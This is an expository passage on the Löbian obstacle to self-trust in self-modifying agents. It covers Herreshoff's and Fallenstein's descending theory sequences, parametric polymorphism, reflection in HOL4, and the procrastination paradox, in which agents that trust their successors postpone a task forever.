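PA can prove for each starting number that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, since the finished calculation, however long, is itself a proof. But in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove that the sequence reaches 0 from *every* starting number. PA does prove "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0", because it can formalize how to construct a proof for any n. But it cannot infer from this that the sequence from every n reaches 0. The uniform soundness schema permits inferences of this form, and Halbach notes that over PA the schema is equivalent to permitting them. So PA+1 proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

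Suppose a lock runs a Goodstein sequence from whatever number the operator enters, and opens when the sequence reaches 0. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that the lock will eventually open for every number. Its successor, which uses PA, can prove this for any number it is given, but it can't approve the design before it knows the number. The example is artificial, but the same kind of loss occurs at every level. For some programs, T+2 proves that they always finish and T+1 does not. This matters because an agent often needs to know that its programs will finish.

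### Three repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft considers several ways for A1 and A0 to use equally strong theories. Three of them look promising and fail.

The first repair changes the standard that an action has to meet. Instead of proving Safe(b), the agent must prove ψ(b), which refers to itself:

ψ(b) ↔ (Safe(b) ∨ □ψ(b))

An action meets the standard if it is safe, or if the agent can prove that it meets the standard. A1 then no longer needs soundness, because if A0 has proved ψ(b), then □ψ(b) is true, and ψ(b) follows from its own definition. However, a chain of such proofs need not end in a proof of safety. T can prove □ψ(b) → ψ(b) from the definition, and by Löb's theorem it then proves ψ(b). This works for every b, including the disastrous ones, so agents with this standard approve every action as well as their successors.

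Another repair keeps the original standard and uses an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …. Each consists of PA and the soundness schema for the next theory in the sequence. An agent with T₀ can build a successor with T₁, which can build one with T₂, and no agent is ever the last. No theory contains its own soundness schema, so Löb's theorem seems not to apply.

T₀ is inconsistent because all the theories have the same form. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by 1 gives a valid T₁ proof, since each axiom about proofs in T₁ becomes the matching axiom about proofs in T₂. This argument is simple enough to formalize in T₀, so T₀ proves that if T₀ proves 0 = 1, T₁ does too. (The statement 0 = 1 contains no index, so it stays the same.) But T₀ also has the axiom "if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem means that it is inconsistent.

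The remaining repair relies on our own belief that T is sound. If T proves that T proves that b is safe, we would conclude that b is safe, and the same goes for any number of repetitions. So we might let the agent act whenever it can show that □ᵏSafe(b) holds for some k, where □ᵏ stands for k repetitions of "T proves that".

The depth has to be open because each generation adds a box. If A0 acts after proving □³Safe(b), then A1, which knows only that A0 has such a proof, gets □⁴Safe(b). The parent of A1 gets one box more, so any fixed limit would eventually be too low. With an open depth, A1 learns from A0's action that

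□(for some k, □ᵏSafe(b))

and it needs

for some k, □ᵏSafe(b).

If A0's proof specified a particular k, A1 could add one to it. But a theory can prove that some number has a property without proving it of any particular number, and an unsound theory can do this even when no such number exists. To rule this out, A1 would have to assume that when T proves "there is such a k", there really is one. This is again an instance of soundness, which the repair was meant to avoid assuming.

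### Demanding a safety proof with every change

In the comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a LessWrong post about research of this kind, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, argued that this work addressed the wrong problem. A program that modifies itself can choose a modification that is easy to reason about. It could, for example, divide all the states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new code might cause. It could then check mechanically whether any sequence of moves leads to disaster. The list may include moves that never happen, which makes the check cautious but not unsafe. More simply, one could require a proof of safety for every modification. This would exclude modifications that are safe but not provably safe, which Steinhardt considered a minor loss.

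Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from requiring a proof with every modification, and that the obstacle arises from this requirement. Steinhardt had good reason to think his first program would be safe, because it would change itself only when it had a proof of safety, and he believed that proofs of safety are correct. When the program designs a successor that works in the same way, it needs the same argument, but by Löb's theorem it can't prove that proofs of safety are correct. Fallenstein also distinguished this from the general difficulty of analysing programs. That difficulty may leave some strange but safe programs without safety proofs, which is no great loss, but the Löbian obstacle stops the agent from proving the safety of the successors its designers want it to build.

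Steinhardt agreed that a successor can't be justified merely by saying that it will act only on proofs. He concluded that the proof of safety should come from examining what the new code does. This is possible for many changes. For example, an agent that replaces a sorting routine with a faster one can prove that both put every list in the same order. Fallenstein replied that this kind of checking does not extend to a long line of successors. The designers of the first agent can't examine the code of the millionth, which a much smarter agent will have written on principles they don't understand. They can only argue that each agent builds safe successors because its own builder made sure that it would, and every agent in the line must be able to make the same argument.

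Amin's recent work on self-modifying programming languages shows what direct checking can achieve. In one of her examples, a running program changes what it means to put a number where the language expects a function, so that "2 3 4" in brackets evaluates to 24, the product. The system accepts the change because a machine-checked proof shows that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. These proofs are about what the new code does, so they don't require trust in anyone's later reasoning. A program can also change the rules for accepting changes, but only if a checker one level up approves, so no checker has to approve its own replacement. Amin leaves open the logic of repeating this from level to level.

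Steinhardt also complained that the researchers had no concrete example of a system that ran into the obstacle, and his own experience with verifying software suggested that systems would not. Fallenstein could offer only simple models, saying that nobody could yet write down a real self-improving AI of the relevant kind. Another participant in the thread defended the problem by arguing that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", although people seem to reason this way all the time.

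Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough. An agent that improves itself may make billions of mostly small changes. If each of a billion changes has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the agent's goal, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The announcement of the 2013 draft pointed out that proofs avoid this accumulation of risk. If the axioms are true, everything proved from them is true, however many proofs the agents go through. Fallenstein suspected that the real disagreement was over whether some more human-like form of reasoning could be equally safe without being subject to Löb's theorem. Steinhardt replied that this was essentially right.

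## Two constructions in which successors keep their mathematical strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft also presents two constructions that partly overcome the Löbian obstacle. It sets four requirements for a full solution:

- *Indefinite trust.* A line of successors can continue for any number of generations without running out of mathematical strength.
- *Coherent quantified belief.* What an agent believes about all numbers fits what it believes about each one. If it can prove of every particular number that it is not a counterexample to some claim, it does not also prove that a counterexample exists.
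- *Reflective trust.* An agent can approve successors that reason as it does.
- *Naturalistic trust.* An agent treats its successor as part of the world and approves it by the standard it applies to any other action.

An agent that starts at T+7 and drops a level with each rewrite cannot trust its successors indefinitely. The plain descending sequence, in which each theory contains the soundness schema for the next, would allow indefinite trust, but its theories are inconsistent. Both constructions in the draft weaken the soundness schema just enough to avoid the inconsistency.

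### Herreshoff's descending sequence

Marcello Herreshoff's construction adds a condition to the plain descending sequence. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (□φ → φ)

in which □ stands for provability in the next theory, Tₙ₊₁. As before, the axioms also cover statements with variables.

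Checking ψ(n) for a particular n is a routine matter of decoding n and seeing whether the result is a valid ZF proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, it never is, and PA can prove this for each particular n. So Tₙ proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, and an agent that uses Tₙ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. This works for every n, so each agent in the line can approve the next.

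Each theory is still slightly weaker than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. But every theory in the sequence is stronger than PA. Since Tₙ proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₁, which proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₂, and so on, each one proves everything that PA+1, PA+2 and every other finite level prove. Every agent in the line can therefore show that the lock with the Goodstein sequence opens for every number.

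Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, although the definition looks circular because T₀ refers to T₁, which refers to T₂, and so on without end, so no theory can be written down first. Stiennon wrote up the proof, by Will Sawin with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

### What the condition prevents and what it costs

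A variant of the self-referential sentence γ from the last section shows how the condition works. Let γ now mean "at least one of the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … does not prove this sentence". In the plain sequence, without the condition, T₀ can reason as follows:

1. Suppose every theory in the sequence proves γ. Then T₁ proves γ, and since T₁ is sound, γ is true. But then some theory does not prove γ, which contradicts the supposition. So some theory does not prove γ, and this is just what γ means. T₀ has proved γ.
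2. The same argument works in T₁, T₂ and every later theory, so all of them prove γ.
3. Lines 1 and 2 contradict each other.

In Herreshoff's sequence, line 1 still works, because T₀ can prove ψ(0). But in line 2, Tₙ must prove ψ(n) to use the soundness of Tₙ₊₁, and it can do this for every n only if ZF is consistent. So T₀ can prove only "if ZF is consistent, every theory in the sequence proves γ". Together with line 1, this lets T₀ prove that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false but, unlike the result without the condition, is not a contradiction in T₀.

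To show that T₀ really is consistent, start with the case in which ZF is inconsistent. Then some numbers code contradictions in ZF. Let n be the smallest. Since ψ(n) is false, the extra axioms of Tₙ add nothing, and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. The earlier conditions are all true, so Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and so on back to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+n. ZF can prove that all these theories are consistent. It can also carry out the rest of this reasoning, so ZF proves

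if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent.

Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF would prove that T₀ is inconsistent, because the derivation of the contradiction can be checked line by line in ZF. By the statement above, ZF would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the later theories, because T₀ proves everything they prove.

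The construction gives indefinite trust but fails the requirement of coherent quantified belief. An agent that uses T₀ can prove ψ(n) for each particular number n, yet it can also prove that ψ fails for some number. It could therefore approve a lock that opens when a search program finds a contradiction in ZF, because it can prove that the lock will open one day, although it never will. The agent can also prove that its line of successors contains an agent whose theory is no stronger than PA, although no agent in the line actually has such a theory.

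This construction does better on the other two requirements. An agent that uses T₅ approves successors by its ordinary standard for actions, and they reason almost exactly as it does. But this argument lets it approve only agents whose theories come later in the sequence, so it could not approve a machine that someone else had built with T₅ or T₃.

Choosing a better condition would not remove the false theorem. If a program can list a sequence of theories, and each theory proves the soundness schema for the next, line 1 of the argument works in all of them. Every theory then proves γ, which is false precisely because they all prove it. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a later forum post, describes the same problem with truth in place of proof. Logicians usually number truth predicates so that each applies to sentences containing lower-numbered ones. If each applies to sentences containing higher-numbered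 ones instead, the resulting theory contains the plain descending sequence and is therefore inconsistent.

### A sound sequence for a narrower class of goals

If soundness is too much for each theory to prove about the next, consistency may be enough. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano in which Tₙ consists of PA and a single further axiom:

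ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

Here ψ(n) concerns contradictions in ZFC. The consistency proof is nearly the same as for Herreshoff's sequence. But once we know that all the theories are consistent, we also know that all these axioms are true, so the theories are sound and don't prove that ZFC is inconsistent.

Consistency is enough for goals like "the reservoir never overflows", which a single moment could refute. Suppose that A0 opens a valve after proving in Tₙ₊₁ that the reservoir will then never overflow, but it does overflow, say at step 5000. If a program can simulate the reservoir, then calculating the first 5000 steps gives a proof in PA that it overflows. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it would prove both that the reservoir overflows and that it doesn't. But Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so A1 can conclude that the reservoir never overflows.

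The argument does not cover a goal such as "the reservoir is full at some point". If the reservoir is never full, no finite simulation can show this, so a consistent theory could still prove that it will be full at some point. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", which assumes that a bounded computation can determine whether the world still exists at a given time.

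Fallenstein also shows that the loss of strength from one agent to the next eventually becomes too small to change a standard measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal. This ordinal roughly measures how complicated an induction the theory can justify. The ordinals in this sequence never rise, and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so from some point on they are all equal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal the ordinal of PA, but had not checked.

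According to Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, no program can list a sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. 2-consistency is stricter than consistency but weaker than soundness. So Fallenstein's theories can't prove much more about one another than they already do. Montalbán and Shavrukov had asked whether the result extends to sequences that are only computable in the limit. Łełyk and Walsh study a more general version of this question and find that the answer depends partly on how one specifies the sequence. The result about listable sequences is the relevant one for an agent that has to write its successor's axioms into a program.

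### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's earlier construction, parametric polymorphism, uses the same theory for every generation. In programming, polymorphic code works unchanged for many types of data. Similarly, one proof here works for many values of κ, a number the theory leaves unspecified.

The theory, Tκ, consists of PA with the additional symbol κ, which stands for some natural number, and an axiom for each statement φ(κ):

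κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

In this axiom, □ means provability in Tκ itself, and φ(κ − 1) is φ(κ) with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, suppose Tκ proves that a pump will run for κ days. If κ is positive, Tκ allows the conclusion that the pump will run for κ − 1 days.

The proof that Tκ is sound is by induction on the value of κ. If κ is 0, every new axiom has a false condition, so all the axioms are true, and so is everything that follows from them. Now assume that everything Tκ proves is true when κ is k, and let κ be k + 1. The new axioms then mean that if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(k) is true, which is what we assumed. So the axioms are true when κ is k + 1, and so are all the theorems. By induction, every theorem of Tκ is true whatever number κ stands for.

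Löb's theorem does no harm because each use of the axiom replaces κ with κ − 1. To use Löb's theorem on a statement φ that doesn't mention κ, Tκ would have to prove □φ → φ, but it can prove this only on the condition that κ > 0. Applying the axiom to the longer statement "if κ > 0, then φ" doesn't remove the condition, because this yields "if κ − 1 > 0, then φ", which has a stricter one.

To see how an agent can use this, suppose that A1 and A0 both control a reservoir and both follow this rule: take an action only after proving in Tκ that it will prevent an overflow for κ steps, counted from the moment of acting. Otherwise do nothing, which we assume is harmless. A1 acts now, and A0 would take over one step later. A1 can justify switching A0 on as follows:

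1. If κ = 0, A1 has no steps to guarantee.
2. If κ > 0, A1 first checks that the reservoir doesn't overflow during the step in which it switches A0 on.
3. A0 will act only after proving in Tκ that its action prevents an overflow for κ steps from then on.
4. By the axiom, A0's action really does prevent an overflow for κ − 1 of those steps.
5. The step that A1 checked and the κ − 1 steps after it make κ steps, which is the guarantee A1 needed.

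If κ were 3, A1 would have to guarantee steps 1, 2 and 3. It would check step 1 itself and rely on A0 for steps 2 and 3. A0's own proof covers steps 2, 3 and 4, so A1 can give up the guarantee for step 4, which it doesn't need. A0 can use the same argument for its successor. The number of steps doesn't shrink from one agent to the next, because A0 again reasons about κ steps, not κ − 1.

This comes closer to trusting an equal than Herreshoff's sequence does, since A1 and A0 use the same theory and the same rule. But the argument depends on time passing between them. Suppose A1 instead asks an identical agent what to do right now and gets a recommendation without the proof. The adviser has proved that the action is safe for κ steps, but A1 can conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1, one fewer than its rule requires. So A1 can trust an equal as a successor but not as an adviser. Since an adviser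 is as much a part of the world as a successor, the construction only partly meets the requirement of naturalistic trust.

### How strong the shared theory is

Tκ is no stronger than PA on statements that don't mention κ. If Tκ proves such a statement, it still proves it when we add the assumption κ = 0. Under that assumption the new axioms add nothing, so PA can prove the statement too. PA can't prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so Tκ can't either.

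However, Tκ can prove that if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. An agent that has to guarantee κ steps can use this result because when κ = 0, it has nothing to guarantee. Similarly, Tκ proves each theorem of PA+2 on the condition that κ is at least 2. An agent that needs one of these theorems can split its proof into cases, checking a single step directly for κ = 1 and using the theorem for all larger values. By checking a few more steps directly, the agent and all its successors can use any finite level in the same way.

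The details of the formalism matter. Bak's *On the Löbian obstacle* lists a 2013 note by Fallenstein whose title includes the phrase "decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism". One can also start from a theory stronger than PA, such as ZFC, if it is sound. The extra axioms make no practical difference to a bounded agent's proof checker, which only has to recognise one more pattern, and finding the proofs remains as hard as before.

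### Why κ is hard to understand as a belief

All the theorems of Tκ are true for every value of κ, so the construction avoids the incoherence of Herreshoff's theories. But it's hard to say what an agent that uses Tκ believes.

A0 starts one step later but still reasons about κ steps, as does every agent after it. This doesn't fit the natural reading of κ as a fact about the world that the agent doesn't know, such as the number of steps left before the world ends. On that reading, A0 should reason about κ − 1 steps. Instead, the supposed end of the world moves one step later with each generation.

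Nor can the agent assume that κ is large enough. If Tκ could prove that κ > 0, the axiom for the statement 0 = 1 would let it prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So the agent can't prove even that κ is at least 1, and it can't conclude from its guarantee for κ steps that the reservoir will be safe tomorrow. We can draw that conclusion because we know from the induction that the guarantee holds for every value of κ, but the agent can't use the induction because it relies on the soundness of Tκ.

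An agent built this way also doesn't care what happens after κ steps. It acts well at every later step only because κ could be any number, so a proof that allowed a disaster at step 1000 would fail for κ = 1000. The agent therefore protects the reservoir indefinitely, although its stated goal is only to protect it for κ steps, and it knows almost nothing about the value of κ.

### Ordinals, satisficers and meliorizers

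Some tasks don't divide into steps this way. Suppose someone has to inspect a dam once, and nobody wants to set the date in advance. A transfinite variant of parametric polymorphism can handle this by letting κ stand for an ordinal below some fixed limit. Its axioms have the form

α < κ → (□φ(κ) → φ(α))

so that whatever the theory proves about κ also holds for every smaller ordinal α. The soundness proof is the same as before, with induction over ordinals in place of induction over numbers. If all the theorems are true for every ordinal below β, the axioms are true when κ is β, and so are all the theorems.

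Each agent now has a budget, an ordinal β, and acts only if it can prove "if β ≤ κ, someone inspects the dam". If it finds no such proof, it inspects the dam itself at once. Suppose A1 has budget β and wants to leave the job to A0, which has a smaller budget, β′. If β ≤ κ, then β′ < κ, so A1 can apply the axiom with β′ as α. If A0 acts on a proof of "if β′ ≤ κ, someone inspects the dam", the axiom gives "if β′ ≤ β′, someone inspects the dam". Since β′ ≤ β′ is true, someone inspects the dam.

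With a budget of ω, A1 can leave the choice of a deadline to A0. A0's budget has to be finite, just as an agent at T+ω has to pick a finite level for its successor. An agent whose budget reaches 0 can't pass the job to a successor.

The agents in the examples so far are satisficers, which accept any action they can prove good enough for the goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider meliorizers, such as the agent with a fallback policy in the last section. A meliorizer looks for an action that is provably at least as good as the fallback, even if it isn't the best possible action.

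A meliorizer could use ordinary parametric polymorphism by counting only the utility it earns in the next κ steps, but then it could not accept a rewrite that gives up utility early to gain more later. Suppose a rewrite earns 1 unit less utility than the fallback in its first step and 0.5 more in each later step. The rewrite breaks even after three steps and is ahead from then on. But theorems of Tκ must be true for every value of κ, and when κ is 1 the rewrite is worse than the fallback, so the agent can never prove that the rewrite is at least as good over κ steps.

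Budgets avoid this problem. The meliorizer can compare the total expected utility of the rewrite with that of the fallback, and approve the rewrite if it proves "if β ≤ κ, the rewrite is at least as good". It can rely on its successor's comparisons by the same argument as in the dam example, as long as the successor has a smaller budget. But every act of trust now uses up some of the budget. With budget 5, an agent can use roughly what PA+5 proves, and its successor can use at most roughly what PA+4 proves. The agents nominally share one theory, but for goals that don't divide into steps, they lose strength much as agents do when moving from T+5 to T+4.

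### Model polymorphism in a working proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. HOL4's logic, higher-order logic (HOL), can express statements about all functions and all properties of numbers, as well as about all numbers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself. Fallenstein thought researchers who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

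The work involves two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 works. Inner HOL is a description of that logic as data, which outer HOL can reason about. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved in HOL4 that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every assignment of objects to its symbols that makes its axioms true. But this doesn't connect inner HOL with the outer world, so a proof in inner HOL that a program never deletes a file shows only that a corresponding statement about sets is true.

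Fallenstein and Kumar connected inner HOL to outer HOL by constructing a model in which the symbols of inner HOL refer to copies of the objects of outer HOL. They then wrote a program that takes a statement and produces a HOL4-checked proof that its inner and outer versions agree. This gives a soundness statement of the familiar form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ." The automation took about 1800 lines of code, with about 1000 lines of supporting proofs.

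MIRI reported that the most important unforeseen difficulty came from a feature of HOL that is also called polymorphism. One definition, such as the length of a list, can apply to lists of numbers, lists of truth values and infinitely many other types. The program handles this by constructing the model only for the finitely many cases that appear in the given statement.

By Gödel's second theorem, HOL cannot prove such soundness statements for itself without an extra assumption, which here is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that can't be reached by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. If one exists, the sets below it provide a model for inner HOL. Proofs in inner HOL can't use the assumption, so this version works for only one generation.

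Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates can't alter the replacement mechanism, one generation of trust is enough. The system can require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and check that the new version's replacement mechanism is an exact copy of its own. The designers need to establish only once that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. Trust has to extend over many generations if an update may also change the replacement mechanism.

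Model polymorphism deals with this case by counting updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system installs a new version v only with a proof in inner HOL of

for every t, if L(t), then v is safe for t updates

where "safe for t updates" also covers every later version that v allows. To verify the first system, the designers check directly that it behaves well until its first update. To show that it is safe for t + 1 updates, they must then show that any version it installs is safe for t updates. If L(t + 1) is true, HOL4 can prove that inner HOL has a model in which L(t) is true. The installed version came with a proof that L(t) makes it safe for t updates, so it is. The designers of each later version can use the same argument in their own proofs, because every update uses up one cardinal and also leaves one update fewer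 to guarantee.

The count t plays the same role as κ, but it is an ordinary variable, so it is clear what the designers must believe. To conclude that the first system is safe for any number of updates, they need L(t) to be true for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinity that set theorists fairly often assume. This assumption is far stronger than anything needed to run an operating system. If it were false, the machine-checked proof would still be valid, but it would no longer show that the system was safe.

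The proof checker Milawa had already handled a narrower kind of self-replacement. It accepts a new version of its whole checker if it receives a proof that the old version could have proved everything the new one can, so the new checker cannot prove more than the old one. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. A system could then, in principle, replace its checker with one that can prove more, as long as the system's own assumptions are strong enough to prove the new checker sound.

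The 2015 work proved these soundness statements but did not include a self-modifying system that used them. MIRI announced that Kumar and Fallenstein would next develop toy agents inside HOL proof assistants, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on the risks of advanced technology. Verification tools have since improved, and Amin argues that this progress, together with large language models, is a reason to revisit self-modifying systems.

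## Why trust in successors can postpone a goal forever

Herreshoff's sequence lets every agent trust the next, but it also leads to a false theorem about contradictions in ZF. The same kind of trust can make an agent with practical goals fail at a very simple task.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button, no matter when. At each step, Fallenstein and Soares let the agent either press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that a press will come later anyway. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, it concludes that it can safely wait. But the same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

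Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2013 technical note, *The Procrastination Paradox*. The paradox is so named because the agent resembles a person who always plans to do a job later.

### The derivation

Version n is the agent in control at step n. Keeping the same code counts as building a successor, so version n has the role of A1 and version n + 1 has the role of A0. P(n) means "version n presses the button", and G(n) means "some version presses the button at step n or later". Version n reasons from the theory Tₙ in Herreshoff's sequence. It waits if Tₙ proves G(n + 1), and otherwise it presses the button.

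With □ standing for provability in Tₙ₊₁, version n can prove the following in Tₙ:

1. P(n + 1) ∨ □G(n + 2). The next version presses unless it has a proof that a later version will. This follows from its code.
2. P(n + 1) → G(n + 1). A press at step n + 1 is a press at step n + 1 or later.
3. □G(n + 2) → G(n + 2). If the next version has proved that a later version will press, then a later version will press. **This is the step that uses trust in the successor.**
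4. G(n + 2) → G(n + 1). A press at step n + 2 or later is also a press at step n + 1 or later.
5. G(n + 1). This follows from the other four lines.

Version n has now proved what its rule requires, so it waits. The same five-line proof works for every n, so every version waits. P(n) and G(n + 1) are then false for every n, even though version n has proved G(n + 1). The proof is short enough that even an agent that limits its search to a modest number of steps can find it.

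The same derivation works if all versions share one theory T that contains its own soundness schema. Line 3 then expresses trust in a successor that uses the same theory. But such a theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so it proves G(n + 1) even without this derivation. The derivation matters more for Herreshoff's theories, because they are consistent and agents that use them still never press the button.

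It is hard to say which version makes the mistake. Version 0 relies on a theorem of version 1, which is false because version 1 relied on a false theorem of version 2, and so on without end. In the comments on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a forum post about a related model, one reader called the agent's reasoning an induction without a base case. Each version passes the task to the next, but nothing shows that any version ever performs it. Every line of the formal proof follows from the axioms of Tₙ, so it has no invalid step, contrary to the reader's conclusion. As the post explains, the fault lies in the axioms, because under them each theory in an endless sequence assumes that the next is sound.

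Sound theories can't produce this failure. If version 0 waits, it has proved that a later version will press the button, and if its theory is sound, one will. So the button example, like the sentence γ in the last section, rules out an endless, listable sequence of sound theories that each prove the next one sound. The two arguments work in much the same way, since a press at step n means that Tₙ failed to prove something.

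### Too much trust and too little

Fallenstein and Soares also state the paradox in terms of utility. Pressing has utility 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does at the next step. The agent presses by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting has a utility of at least 1. It reasons that its next version will either press, which yields 1, or have proved that waiting yields at least 1. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that waiting is as good as pressing.

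Let x be the utility of waiting. If the agent waits at every step, the definition reduces to x = x, which holds for x = 1 as well as for the correct value, 0. Nothing in the agent's description of its problem connects endless waiting with failure.

Now suppose every version reasons from ZFC, which doesn't contain its own soundness schema. For simplicity, let each version search all possible proofs before its step ends, which no real computer could do. A version then presses the button exactly when ZFC can't prove that a later version will. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that a later version will press, so no version would press. A proof in ZFC that a later version will press would therefore give a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no such proof exists if ZFC is consistent, so version 0 finds none and presses the button at once.

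Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. An agent that cannot trust an equal will not hand a reservoir to a good copy of itself, but it also will not leave the button to a copy that will leave it to another copy. It can still leave the button to a simple timer, because it can prove what the timer will do without trusting anyone's proofs.

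A way around the obstacle can therefore permit too much as well as too little. A good one would let the agent hand over the reservoir and still ensure that someone presses the button. The problem of postponement isn't limited to formal proof, since an agent can make the same argument informally if it is confident enough in its successor's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which avoids the obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities, allows almost the same postponement.

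One reader of the forum post doubted that this problem was worth solving. He argued that agents can't pass a task on forever in real life, and that many ways of reasoning break down when an agent can wait as long as it likes. The post's author agreed that the trouble comes from infinity. But researchers wanted an infinite line of agents that each trust the next, because that would solve the tiling problem, and the paradox shows that agents in such a line prove something false.

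The paradox can also do harm in a world that doesn't last forever, as long as the agent's *model* of the world has no last step. If the machine breaks down after a million steps but the agent's model leaves this out, the agent will wait a million times and then break down with the button unpressed.

### Goals with and without a deadline

The simplest fix is to give the agent a deadline. Suppose a press counts only if it comes by step 100. To leave the task to version 101, version 100 would have to prove that some version presses after step 100 and by step 100. Its theory can refute that statement, so if the theory is consistent, it can't also prove it. Version 100 therefore presses if nobody has done so before. Version 99 can rely on this and wait, and so can version 98. The agent may wait until step 100, but it will press by then.

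A deadline helps because it lets finitely many steps show that the agent has failed. Goals differ in what a finite record of events can establish about them:

| Goal | Can a finite record show success? | Can a finite record show failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button by step 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Never let the reservoir overflow | No | Yes |
| Press the button at some time | Yes | No |
| Answer every request at some time | No | No |

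If any failure to achieve the goal would show up in a finite record, Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories lets every generation trust the next. A program must be able to simulate both the agents and their surroundings, so each agent has to stop searching for proofs after a fixed time.

The reservoir goal has no final date, but in effect it sets a deadline at every step, because the reservoir must not overflow at any step. An agent can't put off preventing a flood at step 50 until step 51. The two goals in the lower half of the table set no such deadlines, because a press may still come after any number of steps without one.

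A deadline doesn't work for goals when nobody can name a suitable date in advance. If a laboratory wants a cure for a disease and sets a deadline of twenty years, its agent will see no value in a plan that is certain to succeed in year twenty-one. A very late deadline avoids this problem but lets the agent wait much longer. The goal "answer every request at some time" needs a separate deadline for each request, such as ten steps after it arrives.

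### Utility that falls with delay

An agent can also do without a fixed date if it loses something by waiting. Suppose the button starts a generator, which provides 1 unit of utility in every step that it runs. The agent multiplies utility by 0.9 for each step it has to wait for it. Starting the generator now is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Pressing one step later is worth 9, two steps later 8.1, and never pressing 0. If the agent waits at every step, the value x of waiting must satisfy x = 0.9x instead of x = x. The only solution is 0, so the agent no longer rates endless waiting as highly as pressing.

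To make this work with proofs, Fallenstein and Soares have the agent compare the discounted totals of a plan and of its fallback. They show that "the plan is at least as good as the fallback" is equivalent to a statement about finite stretches of time. For all numbers N and M,

(what the plan earns up to step N) + (the most it could earn afterwards) ≥ (what the fallback earns up to step M).

Suppose the fallback is to press now and the plan is to wait. By the end of step 0, the plan has earned nothing, and it can earn at most 9 afterwards. The fallback earns about 9.02 in its first 22 steps. These figures refute the claim that waiting is at least as good, so an agent with a consistent theory can't prove it and presses now. Fallenstein's theories provide enough trust for claims of this form, and a line of agents that use them can continue indefinitely.

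Discounting still permits useful delays. Suppose the generator is faulty and provides only 0.5 units per step. Starting it now is worth 5, while first spending one step on a repair that restores full output is worth 9. The agent repairs the generator and then starts it, because waiting another step would reduce the value to 8.1.

Even with discounting, an agent can still postpone its goal forever if the reward for waiting can grow without limit. Suppose each step of preparation increases the generator's output by 20%. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, starting it after n steps is worth 10 × 1.08ⁿ, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Each version sees that its successor could get 8% more by pressing, and trusts it to wait only for something at least as good. So every version waits, and the generator never starts. Fallenstein and Soares rule this out by capping the utility of any single step at 1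 and requiring the discount factors to have a finite sum.

Discounting rules out the agent's original goal, which valued a late button press as much as an early one. It also makes the agent care very little about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps has less than a thirty-thousandth of the total weight, so the agent would accept a catastrophe at step 101 in return for a small gain today. With a factor closer to 1, the same problem still occurs, but later.

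### Goals that finitely many actions nearly settle

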